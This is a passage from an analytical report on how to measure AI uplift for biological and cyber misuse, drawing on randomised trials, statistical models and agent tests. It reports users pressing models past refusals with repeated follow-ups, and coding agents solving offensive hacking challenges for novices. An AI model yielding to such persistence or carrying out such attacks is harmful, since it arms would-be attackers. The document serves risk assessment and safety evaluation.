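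Among grant applicants and terrorist organisations, the last failure before a success was on average better than the first, which would not be the case if success were only a matter of luck. The same was probably true of start-ups, though the evidence was weaker. But long runs of failure were more common in all three sets of records than luck alone would produce, and they would be rare if everyone learned steadily.

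Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which an attempt consists of many separate parts, each with a score between 0 and 1. For each part of a new attempt, a person either makes a new version or reuses the best version from the last $k$ attempts. If that best version scored $x^*$, the chance of making a new one is $(1-x^*)^\alpha$, so people mostly reuse good parts. $\alpha$ sets how strongly the old version's score affects this choice.

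With $k=0$, every attempt starts from scratch and nobody improves. If $k$ is above $1/\alpha$, people keep the good parts from one attempt to the next, and their attempts become better and quicker. Below that threshold, performance may improve a little at first and then stall, because people lose good parts before they can build on them. They work no less than the others, but they keep redoing parts that were already right.

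The records fit this account fairly well. People and organisations that eventually succeeded started out about as well as those that never did, and failed about as many times. But those that succeeded improved between their first and second attempts and took less and less time between failures, while the others did neither. Yin and colleagues sorted cases by eventual outcome, so something missing from the records, such as new money or a skilled recruit, could also have separated the two groups.

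The model assumes that people can see how well each part went. Someone who learns only that the whole attempt failed doesn't know which parts to keep, and may discard one that worked. If an AI system can work out from a failed result what went wrong, it might help a persistent misuser more than a single-attempt trial would show. But it might also confidently blame the wrong part.

### The best of a group

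Many outcomes, such as the quality of a plan, are a matter of degree. Suppose that scores without AI follow a normal distribution. The expected score of one person picked at random is the average, and the expected best score among 20 people is about 1.87 standard deviations above it.

Suppose that AI raises the average by 0.3 but cuts the spread by 20%, as it might if it helped novices more than skilled users. The expected best of 20 then falls slightly, from 1.87 to $0.3 + 0.8 \times 1.87 = 1.79$, even though the average has risen.

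AI can also lower the average result while raising the best one. It might lower the average by 0.3 and widen the spread by 20%, for instance if most people waste time on its wrong answers while a few learn to use it very well. The best of 20 is then 1.94, even though an ordinary trial would show that AI made the average result worse.

| People in the group | Without AI | AI raises average, narrows spread | AI lowers average, widens spread |
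|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.31 | 2.71 |

*Expected best score, in standard deviations of the scores without AI.*

In both cases, the sign of the effect changes between nine and ten people, so a trial that reports only averages gives the right sign for smaller groups and the wrong one for larger groups. Averages can also mislead when a task has a pass mark. If a dangerous task requires a score of 2, about 2.3% of people can do it without AI. In the case where AI narrows the spread, only about 1.7% can do it with AI, even though the average score is higher.

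Innovation researchers have used this kind of calculation for years, because companies also want a few excellent ideas rather than many decent ones. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, list four things that determine how good a group's chosen idea will be: the average quality of its ideas, the number of ideas, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell which are good.

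Actual AI systems do not always reduce the spread. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 product ideas from American business students with 200 from GPT-4, and asked college-age people how likely they would be to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for GPT-4's, or 49.3% when the researchers showed GPT-4 some successful earlier ideas. The spread was similar in each set. A higher average with a similar spread should also improve the best ideas, and 35 of the 40 best came from GPT-4. However, Terwiesch and colleagues cite work by Koivisto and Grassini on a different creative task, in which chatbots beat the average person but the best human ideas were at least as good as the chatbots'. Both studies compared AI with people, so the spread could behave differently in an uplift study,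 which compares people with and without AI.

GPT-4's ideas were also more alike than the students' ideas, which can matter even if each idea is good. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, proves that giving such a system more information about a task can lower the expected quality of its best idea from a fixed number of tries. The proof applies when the best ideas are less obvious, so that extra information draws the system towards more obvious ones.

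### Picking the right person in advance

The best-of-20 figure assumes that all 20 people do the work and that the group can recognise the best result. This is reasonable for a task where success or failure is obvious. A group that can make only one serious attempt has the harder problem of choosing the person beforehand, using some observable sign of ability.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between that sign and performance on the real task, and suppose that both follow normal distributions. The person with the best sign among 20 has an expected score $1.87\rho$ standard deviations above average. If $\rho$ is 0.5, this is about 0.93 standard deviations, half of what the group would get by always picking its best member. If $\rho$ is zero, choosing by the sign is no better than choosing at random.

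Poor judgement makes the average more important again. If AI raises the average by 0.3 and cuts the spread by 20%, a group with $\rho$ at 0.5 expects $0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.93 = 1.05$ with AI, compared with 0.93 without. AI would stop helping only if $\rho$ were above about 0.8. In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, groups were weak judges of their own ideas. Groups whose members first worked alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same time as groups that worked together throughout, and judged their ideas better, though still poorly. Sharing ideas early did not help much either, since ideas that built on a previous one were worse on average. A trial in which people work separately may therefore handicap them less than expected.

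In the biology trial, a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted who would succeed at growing cells, so a group would have some basis for choosing people. Each standard deviation on the test multiplied the odds of success by 1.9 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.9). About 62% of participants across both arms succeeded, so someone one standard deviation above average would have had a chance of roughly 76%, and the best scorer in a group of 20 roughly 85%. Neither previous experience with AI nor previous biology experience, within the narrow range that the trial admitted, predicted success. The researchers gave the reasoning test at the end, only 127 people took it, and they analysed only this task because too few people finished the others. It is therefore much less clear that the test would identify the few who could complete the whole sequence. Watching people do an early part of the real work might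 be a better guide, as success at one task went with success at another.

### People choose their own route

A trial gives everybody the same task, but outside the trial people can choose what to attempt, and they tend to choose something they are good at. In one of the earliest economic models of self-selection, A. D. Roy considered people who can either hunt rabbits or catch fish. He asked whether the best hunters would hunt and the best fishermen would fish. The answer depends on how widely each skill varies, whether the same people tend to have both, and the technology available for each.

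In modern notation, a person's return is $a_0 + e_0$ in the first occupation and $a_1 + e_1$ in the second. The $a$ terms are the averages for the whole population and the $e$ terms are how far this person is above or below them. If switching to the second occupation costs $C$, the person switches when

$$a_1 + e_1 - C > a_0 + e_0$$

People who switch are therefore not a random sample, and their average return in the second occupation can be well above $a_1$.

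An invented example shows how this affects a trial of misuse. A hundred people can each attempt an attack by a laboratory route or by some other route. For simplicity, the two routes cost the same and AI helps only with the laboratory route.

| Chance of success | 80 of the people | The other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory route without AI | 2% | 12% |
| Laboratory route with AI | 11% | 12% |
| Other route | 10% | 4% |

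A trial that assigns everyone to the laboratory route finds a success rate of 4.0% without AI and 11.2% with it, a ratio of 2.8. If people can choose, only the 20 choose the laboratory without AI, and the expected number of successes is 10.4, with 2.4 in the laboratory and 8.0 elsewhere. With AI, all 100 choose the laboratory, and the expected number is 11.2. Total successes hardly change because the other 80 already had an option that was nearly as good, but laboratory successes rise more than fourfold, from 2.4 to 11.2.

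The trial's ratio of 2.8 matches neither change. It is too high for a government worried about attacks of any kind, and too low for one worried about biological attacks in particular, which might kill far more people.

Unlike real people, Roy's hunters know how much they would catch. A misuser may also choose a route because of a belief, a grievance or a job he once had. The example is still a reason for caution about trials that fix the task. Even the biology trial did not fix it completely, because participants could choose which tasks to work on at any time. Hong and colleagues caution that this makes it hard to separate the effect of AI on any one task from the effect of those choices.

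### How many people try

The laboratory successes in that example rose mainly because five times as many people attempted the laboratory route. The expected number of successes is

$$\text{expected successes} = \text{number who try} \times \text{success rate}$$

A trial can estimate how AI changes the success rate, but not how it changes the number of people who try, because the researchers decide how many take part. Suppose that without AI, ten people attempt something and each has a 5% chance of success. With AI, 30 people attempt it, but the newcomers are less able and the average chance falls to 3%. The expected number of successes still rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of at least one success rises from about 40% to 60%.

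Book publishing has already gone through a change of this kind. Monthly releases of e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the average new book attracted fewer readers than before, but more books were moderately successful. In the January version of their paper, the top 1,000 monthly releases in each category were better than before, but the top 100 were not.

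Self-selection explains most of the fall in quality. Inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had sold poorly, were more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap between AI books and other books remained. Judging AI by the average AI-assisted book would therefore underestimate what it did for a given writer.

The tripling is weak evidence about crime. Publishing a bad e-book is legal and costs almost nothing, and writing the text used to be most of the work. A would-be attacker still needs materials, money and the willingness to hurt people, and AI may change none of these. Direct evidence on whether AI leads more people to attempt misuse would have to come from sources other than trials.

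The biology trial offers two hints about how AI might affect the number of people who try. More participants in the AI arm than in the control arm started each task, which suggests that AI makes it easier to begin. People's expectations of AI may also decide whether they try at all. Between the second week and the eighth, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. If would-be misusers overrate AI in the same way, a model that improves nobody's chances could still produce more attempts. If each person has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with 10 people and 64% with 20.

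## Randomised trials of AI help in biology

The laboratory trial that supplied the success rates in the last section took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* By then AI systems were already outscoring specialists on written tests. For instance, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It was much less clear whether such systems could help beginners do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

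### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited their 153 novices around Boston, mostly undergraduates. Nobody could have more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using AI systems, and a computer program then randomly assigned them to the AI arm or the control arm. Both arms had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

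The five tasks were pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, since someone trying to build a virus from its genetic code would need to do all three. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, so participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

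The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, as well as the internet. The control arm had search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked AI systems, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants handed in samples under code names, so the scientists who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came from.

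### A small effect or a small sample

Few participants completed the core sequence. The completion rate was 5.2% in the AI arm and 6.6% in the control arm, a ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

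Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates. Their pilot work suggested 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and they sized the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Biology experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. The control arm's actual rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

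The main result rules out the gain of 21.6 percentage points that the researchers planned for, because the 95% interval for the difference between the arms ends at a gain of 6.9 points. The result doesn't rule out a gain of a few points, which could still matter to a group with many members.

Results for the separate tasks were mostly a little better with AI:

| Task | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
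| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence | 5% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The AI arm also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

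Hong and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only the participants who had kept to the programme, which in nearly every case meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. This left 64 people in each arm. In the AI arm, 79.7% grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% in the control arm, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance fell from 6% to 2.5%. This kind of per-protocol comparison gave a misleading result in the Coronary Drug Project, but here it changes less than the fall in probability suggests. The researchers removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, and only two of those removed from each arm had succeeded. This raised the success rate in both arms, but the ratio between the rates moved only from 1.25 to 1.28.

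Attendance is a weak sign of effort, since a person can attend every session and do very little. The per-protocol figure may therefore not be the better guide to what a determined misuser could gain, even though he would not skip sessions. Equal numbers of people stayed in both arms, but they may have been different kinds of people. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for having tested several tasks, because they held that each measured a distinct skill, but running more tests makes it more likely that one will look impressive by luck.

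After seeing how few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combines all five tasks in a single statistical model, which estimates an effect for each task but lets the estimates influence one another. For a typical task of this kind, the model puts the success rate with AI at about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps. Its estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, even though four people finished the sequence with AI and five without, because the estimate also depends on the tasks where AI did better. The model is more informative than the raw count, but only if one accepts that results on pipetting and cell growing are evidence of how much AI helps with the other tasks.

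A fivefold effect is well outside the model's interval. In the Forecasting Research Institute's companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

Counting only finished tasks also misses partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four harder tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA. On that task, participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were correct about as often as the control arm's.

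### Conditions that a misuser would not share

Several rules that made the trial safe and orderly also separate it from the situation of a real misuser.

| In the trial | For a misuser |
|---|---|
| No studying the subject outside sessions | Can read and practise at any hour |
| No contact with anyone who could help | May have accomplices or ask strangers |
| Laboratory and materials provided | Has to find premises, equipment and supplies |
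| Safety classifiers switched off | May meet refusals and filters |
| Tasks set separately | Has to make each step work with the next |

Some of these conditions make the work easier than it would be for a misuser and others make it harder, and most apply to both arms. Being given a laboratory, for example, surely raised success in both arms, but its effect on the difference between them is less obvious. Participants did not have to find suppliers or set up equipment, and AI might have helped more or less with those tasks than with the bench work. The only condition that affected just the AI arm was the lack of classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Without them, participants in that arm had more help than the public would get from the same models.

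Participants were paid partly by the hour. They also received "a bonus upon completion of the protocol", but the paper does not specify whether they earned it by staying until the end or by succeeding at the tasks. This matters here because a bonus for staying would reward attendance rather than effort. Ethics boards use "completion bonus" to mean a payment for staying. Duke IRB's *Compensation and Payments to Research Participants and Research Personnel* (2025), the policy of one American university's ethics board, ordinarily discourages such bonuses and does not allow them to be large enough to sway people who would otherwise withdraw. Whatever the bonus rewarded, attendance in the biology trial was very good, averaging 37 of 39 sessions.

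Participants also rated their effort on a standard workload questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 in both arms in the first week. By the eighth it was 5.4 in the control arm and 5.1 in the AI arm, a small gap given how widely individuals' ratings varied. So there is little sign that a large change in effort contributed to the measured effect of AI. However, participants rated only the tasks they were working on that day, so the ratings miss anyone who had given up on a task. They also don't measure how hard the same people would have worked for something they badly wanted.

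Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to about 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. About 40% had no recorded image uploads, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The true share who never uploaded an image is probably lower, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's systems but not Anthropic's. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

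One of the trial's lead researchers, writing for METR, suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the tools well, and that the trial therefore measured their skill with the models as well as the models themselves. The data neither confirm this nor rule it out. People who used more tokens or uploaded more images were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, so heavy use may partly be a sign of trouble. According to the METR post, researchers do not yet know whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

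The models tested are now more than a year old. Four new models came out during the trial, and participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues point to newer, specialised biology systems that make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, a task on which the mid-2025 models often failed participants. People's familiarity with AI is also changing, so the same models might help a new group of novices more than they helped the first. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, and the METR post argues for a similar trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year.

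### Much larger gains on a computer

AI helped novices far more when they answered questions than when they handled cells. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"), with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

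The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The ratio of success rates, the measure used in the earlier sections, is about 3.4. This is still a large effect, well above the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task.

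Only part of the comparison was randomised. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI from one task to the next in a fixed pattern. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but something they learned from the AI on one question may have helped them on the next, which they were supposed to answer without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and typically completed one coding task each.

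The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. On LAB-Bench, a public benchmark, the scores were 61% and 42%. There were exceptions, such as a set of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%.

Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, and that 83% of those with access tried to check its answers. Extra effort may therefore lower a novice's score if he spends it overruling a correct answer, whereas in the model of effort from the economics experiments, working harder always helped.

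On most of the problem sets, however, assisted participants' scores rose as they spent longer on a question, while the control group's scores hardly changed. The gap between the two groups therefore grew with time spent, at least up to the limits the researchers set. This is the most direct sign in these trials that a short session could understate what a patient person gains from AI. But it comes from answering questions, and in the laboratory heavier users of AI did not clearly do better.

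The exception was a long virology exercise, on which the control group scored 58% and the assisted group 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everybody the scientific paper that the exercise was based on. They think AI had little to add because participants no longer had to find the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so it is hard to tell how much of the lack of improvement was due to the paper.

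Novices with AI help beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score. The comparison would have been fairer with equal time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on most sets.

A misuser also has to know when his plan is good enough to act on, and AI helped only a little with this. When participants said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% of the time without it. AI also made participants' written comments more frustrated, though also more confident, so it may increase persistence less than its usefulness would suggest. In the laboratory trial, reported frustration was similar in the two arms.

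Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. Some of these participants may never have met a refusal, and others may have met one and not thought it worth recording. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless draw a strong conclusion about safeguards from this figure.

The difference between the two trials is less surprising given that they measured different outcomes. On a written question, participants can hand in what the AI produced, so their scores depend heavily on how good the AI is. In a laboratory, they have to carry out the instructions themselves, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. This kind of written test is therefore better evidence about the planning stage of an attack than about the practical work.

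### Smaller trials

Anthropic's trials of its AI system Claude concern an earlier stage, acquiring a biological weapon. The laboratory trial left this stage out by giving participants everything they needed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran extended trials with novices when it evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, and found notable uplift. This contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of its protections.

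Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. If one in ten people succeeds without AI, a trial with ten people per arm would need at least six successes in the AI arm for the difference to be statistically significant on the test Hong and colleagues used. Graded scores carry more information than a yes-or-no result, so a small trial that marks plans on a scale can detect somewhat smaller effects. Companies have a practical reason to keep trials small. The METR post estimates that they typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

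Ten people also took part in a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, five with OpenAI's o1 model and five with only the internet. They were employees of the laboratory who had never done this kind of work, and they attempted a common three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the paper that reports the study, lists the result of every attempt:

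| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

On the first attempt, the ratio was 3. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. A second attempt helped the control group more, and the ratio fell to 1.3. Experts gave brief guidance to anyone in either group who got stuck. This probably helped people who would otherwise have failed, making the groups look more alike.

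The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task was too easy to be very informative, because most people completed it without AI. Hong and colleagues' core sequence was so hard that almost nobody in either arm finished it. A trial needs a task that a fair number of people will complete in at least one arm. Both teams misjudged the difficulty of their tasks even though they had tested them beforehand.

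The Los Alamos paper argues that studies of this kind should aim to describe how people use AI rather than test for statistically significant differences. Watching people work revealed problems that a success rate would have missed. In an early version of the set-up, participants could talk to the AI and show it their bench on video, but it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Participants also found o1's answers so long that reading them slowed the work. Determined people might well learn to work around these problems, but observing five users cannot show how many would.

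### Bonuses and clean control arms

Zhang and colleagues' platform recorded every request to the models it hosted, but they could not rule out that people in the control condition used a chatbot on another device. They argue that this was unlikely because most of the people answering written questions were staff who worked on site for an hourly wage, with no reward for performance, and so had little reason to cheat. They relied on the same reasoning when a few participants discovered that some of the questions were available online in full. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and trusted that they complied.

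The argument is reasonable, but participants who had no reason to cheat also had no reason to try very hard. A large bonus for correct answers would give them a reason to do both, and the most useful way to cheat in the control arm is to use AI despite the rule against it.

A larger bonus could make the measured uplift smaller while the real uplift grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that the bonus makes everyone work harder, which raises success in both arms but raises it more with AI. It also leads 40% of the control arm to use AI secretly, and they benefit from it as much as the AI arm does.

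| | Hourly pay | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 10% | 20% |
| Success with AI | 30% | 50% |
| True uplift | 20 points | 30 points |
| Control arm secretly using AI | 0% | 40% |
| Success recorded in the control arm | 10% | 32% |
| Measured uplift | 20 points | 18 points |

The correction for students who never opened the assistant would work here too, since the share of people using AI differs between the arms by 60 percentage points and 18 divided by 0.6 is 30. But the researchers would have to know how many people had cheated, and cheats have a reason to deny it, since admitting it might cost them the bonus. If only 10% of the control arm admitted cheating, the researchers would divide 18 by 0.9 and get 20, the same as in the trial with hourly pay, and might conclude that incentives made no difference.

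Hong and colleagues relied less on trust. Their participants worked on site, on laptops and phones supplied by the study, behind firewalls that blocked AI. In the exit survey, four of the 76 control participants said they had used AI for help once or occasionally, 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four changed none of the conclusions. Assuming the 65 answered truthfully, even if the seven had also used AI, and all 11 had gained as much from it as the AI arm did, the estimated gain in growing cells would rise only from 13.6 percentage points to about 16.

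Such controls let researchers offer larger rewards without losing the comparison, though they cannot stop a participant from reading up at home. They also limit how much participants can work. The biology trial forbade participants to study the subject outside sessions and gave them their assigned tools for only four hours a day. A strongly motivated person would want to spend the evening finding out why the day's work had failed, but the rules prohibited this.

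Researchers also face ethical limits on what they can pay participants. The Los Alamos paper suggests that pay could imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but warns against paying so much that it coerces participants or makes them feel indebted in a way that affects the results. It adds that pay may attract people who care mainly about the money and so approach the work differently. It assumes that most such studies will use college students, whom it expects to be highly motivated and already familiar with AI. In the biology trial, four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and both arms rated their own effort slightly lower at the end than at the beginning.

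## A randomised trial of AI help in cyber attacks

Participants in the two arms of the biology trial reported working about equally hard. A later trial of computer hacking, however, found signs that access to AI changed how far novices were willing to go. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, commissioned the trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

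The institute tested how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants tried to break into practice computer systems. Some were novices and others were technical people, a few with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used these models as chatbots and had eight hours to work. The tasks formed three *attack chains*, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack.

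### Three attack chains

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains, like the core sequence in the biology trial, provide little evidence about uplift. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates for completing whole chains were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues say the evidence that novices gained more is limited.

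A trial of about this size can give only imprecise estimates of how much AI helps novices and whether it helps them more than technical people. Suppose a trial had 40 people per arm in each skill group, and AI raised completion from 30% to 48% among novices and from 60% to 65% among technical people. The 95% interval for the novices' 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. Their gain would be 13 points larger than the technical people's, but the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −17 to 43 points.

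Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker people more than stronger ones. If so, a group that can pick its best member may gain less from AI than the average participant did. But technical people may also have gained little because many of them could finish the easiest chain without AI.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures compare only people who finished, and the finishers in the two arms may differ despite random assignment. If AI helped some slow novices finish just before the deadline, their times would have raised the AI arm's average. The speedup for novices who would have finished anyway could then be greater than 2.2 times. A persistent attacker could use the time saved to make another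 attempt.

### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would make all the steps easier. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

Determined misusers need no extra motivation, and they can learn basic skills from ordinary courses if they have months to spare. Help getting started matters much more to a novice who would otherwise have given up in the first hour. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

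AI therefore probably increased participants' effort in this trial, so researchers cannot treat effort as fixed. A government worried about how many people might attempt an attack would want to count the gain from this extra effort, but it would want to exclude that gain if it were worried about a single committed group that would have kept going anyway.

Separating that gain from the rest is hard because AI also changes who reaches the later questions. Suppose each arm has 100 novices. In the control arm, 30 get past the first question and 15 finish the chain. In the AI arm, 66 get past the first question and 33 finish. The uplift is 18 percentage points, as in the real trial. In both arms, half of those who got past the first question finished, so AI seems to have helped only at the start.

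However, 36 of the 66 would have been stuck on the first question without AI, and they are probably weaker than the other 30. The 33 finishers could be divided between these two groups in different ways:

| Number who finish | Control arm | AI arm, case A | AI arm, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 30 who would pass the first question anyway | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| Of the 36 who pass it only with AI | 0 | 18 | 12 |
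| Total | 15 | 33 | 33 |

A determined misuser is more like the 30. AI doesn't change their chance of finishing in case A, but raises it from 50% to 70% in case B. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because the researchers cannot tell which of the 66 would have passed the first question without help.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future studies focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Starting everyone at the bottleneck would also solve this problem, because random assignment would give both arms the same mix of people there.

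### Persistence that does not help

Even when AI keeps people working, the extra effort may not achieve much. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people in a 24-hour university "capture-the-flag" hacking contest, in which contestants solve security puzzles and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. The participants had an AI assistant and received $10 for taking part in the study.

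Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the assistant the whole puzzle and hoped for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. Novices who asked the assistant to explain things, and used what they learned in their next attempt, scored higher than their peers. One participant who worked this way came second among those who reported no experience in any area of the contest. But there was no control arm, and early success may have encouraged these novices to keep going, so it is unclear how much their persistence contributed to their scores.

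Most participants had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command fully before running it. During the contest, they typically ran the assistant's suggestions immediately, and the median time between receiving a suggestion and sending back the result was 23 seconds. Contestants had good reason to hurry and risked little by making a mistake, whereas a mistake could get a real attacker caught.

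### Refusals and people with little at stake

In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or one in five of the AI arm) needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient.

Asking several more times after a refusal uses up a meaningful part of a volunteer's eight hours, and the volunteer can drop the question without serious consequences. A misuser who has planned an attack for months loses only a few minutes by asking again, so the delay in the trial is weak evidence that refusals would stop him. But the volunteers also risked little by asking again, while a developer may ban a misuser who keeps asking.

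The number of follow-ups depends on the person as well as the model. Someone who gives up after the first refusal never sends a third follow-up, so a more determined group might well produce a figure above 40% with the same models. The increase would come from more persistent users, though it would look like the result of stricter safeguards.

A trial with novices may overstate how often refusals would hinder experienced users. In the hacking contest, people who had solved at most five security challenges with AI made up a little over half of the participants, but their logs contained 91% of the refusals and similar errors. Tang and colleagues think that much of the participants' frustration came from how they used the AI rather than from the models' limits.

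### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot leaves the user to carry out its advice, whereas an AI *agent* runs commands itself, reads the results and chooses the next step. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND team gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

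This was a test of software, with no novices and no control arm. The researchers already knew the challenges, and a novice might not notice that a process had stopped responding. The runs were also not fully independent, because one model saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress. These reservations are small compared with the result, since the harder chains had defeated almost everyone in the trial.

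If researchers repeated the trial with such an agent, almost all participants might complete the harder chains, up from almost none, and their effort would matter much less. People would still have to choose to try and be able to install the software. Sperisen and colleagues regard installation as a barrier for some non-technical users, but one that is falling quickly.

The RAND team's models were newer and also worked as agents. Tang and colleagues' contest helps to separate the effects of these two changes, because they also ran agents on the same puzzles, using models that were available to the human contestants. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for under $100. This would have put it second among the human teams. The same agent scored only 1,100 with the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. A strong model working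 as an agent therefore outscored most teams using an AI assistant, but a weak model still scored poorly as an agent.

A trial that provides only chatbots can thus understate how much the same models would help someone who runs them as agents. Misusers already run models this way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and found that 80% had misused Claude Code, a coding agent.

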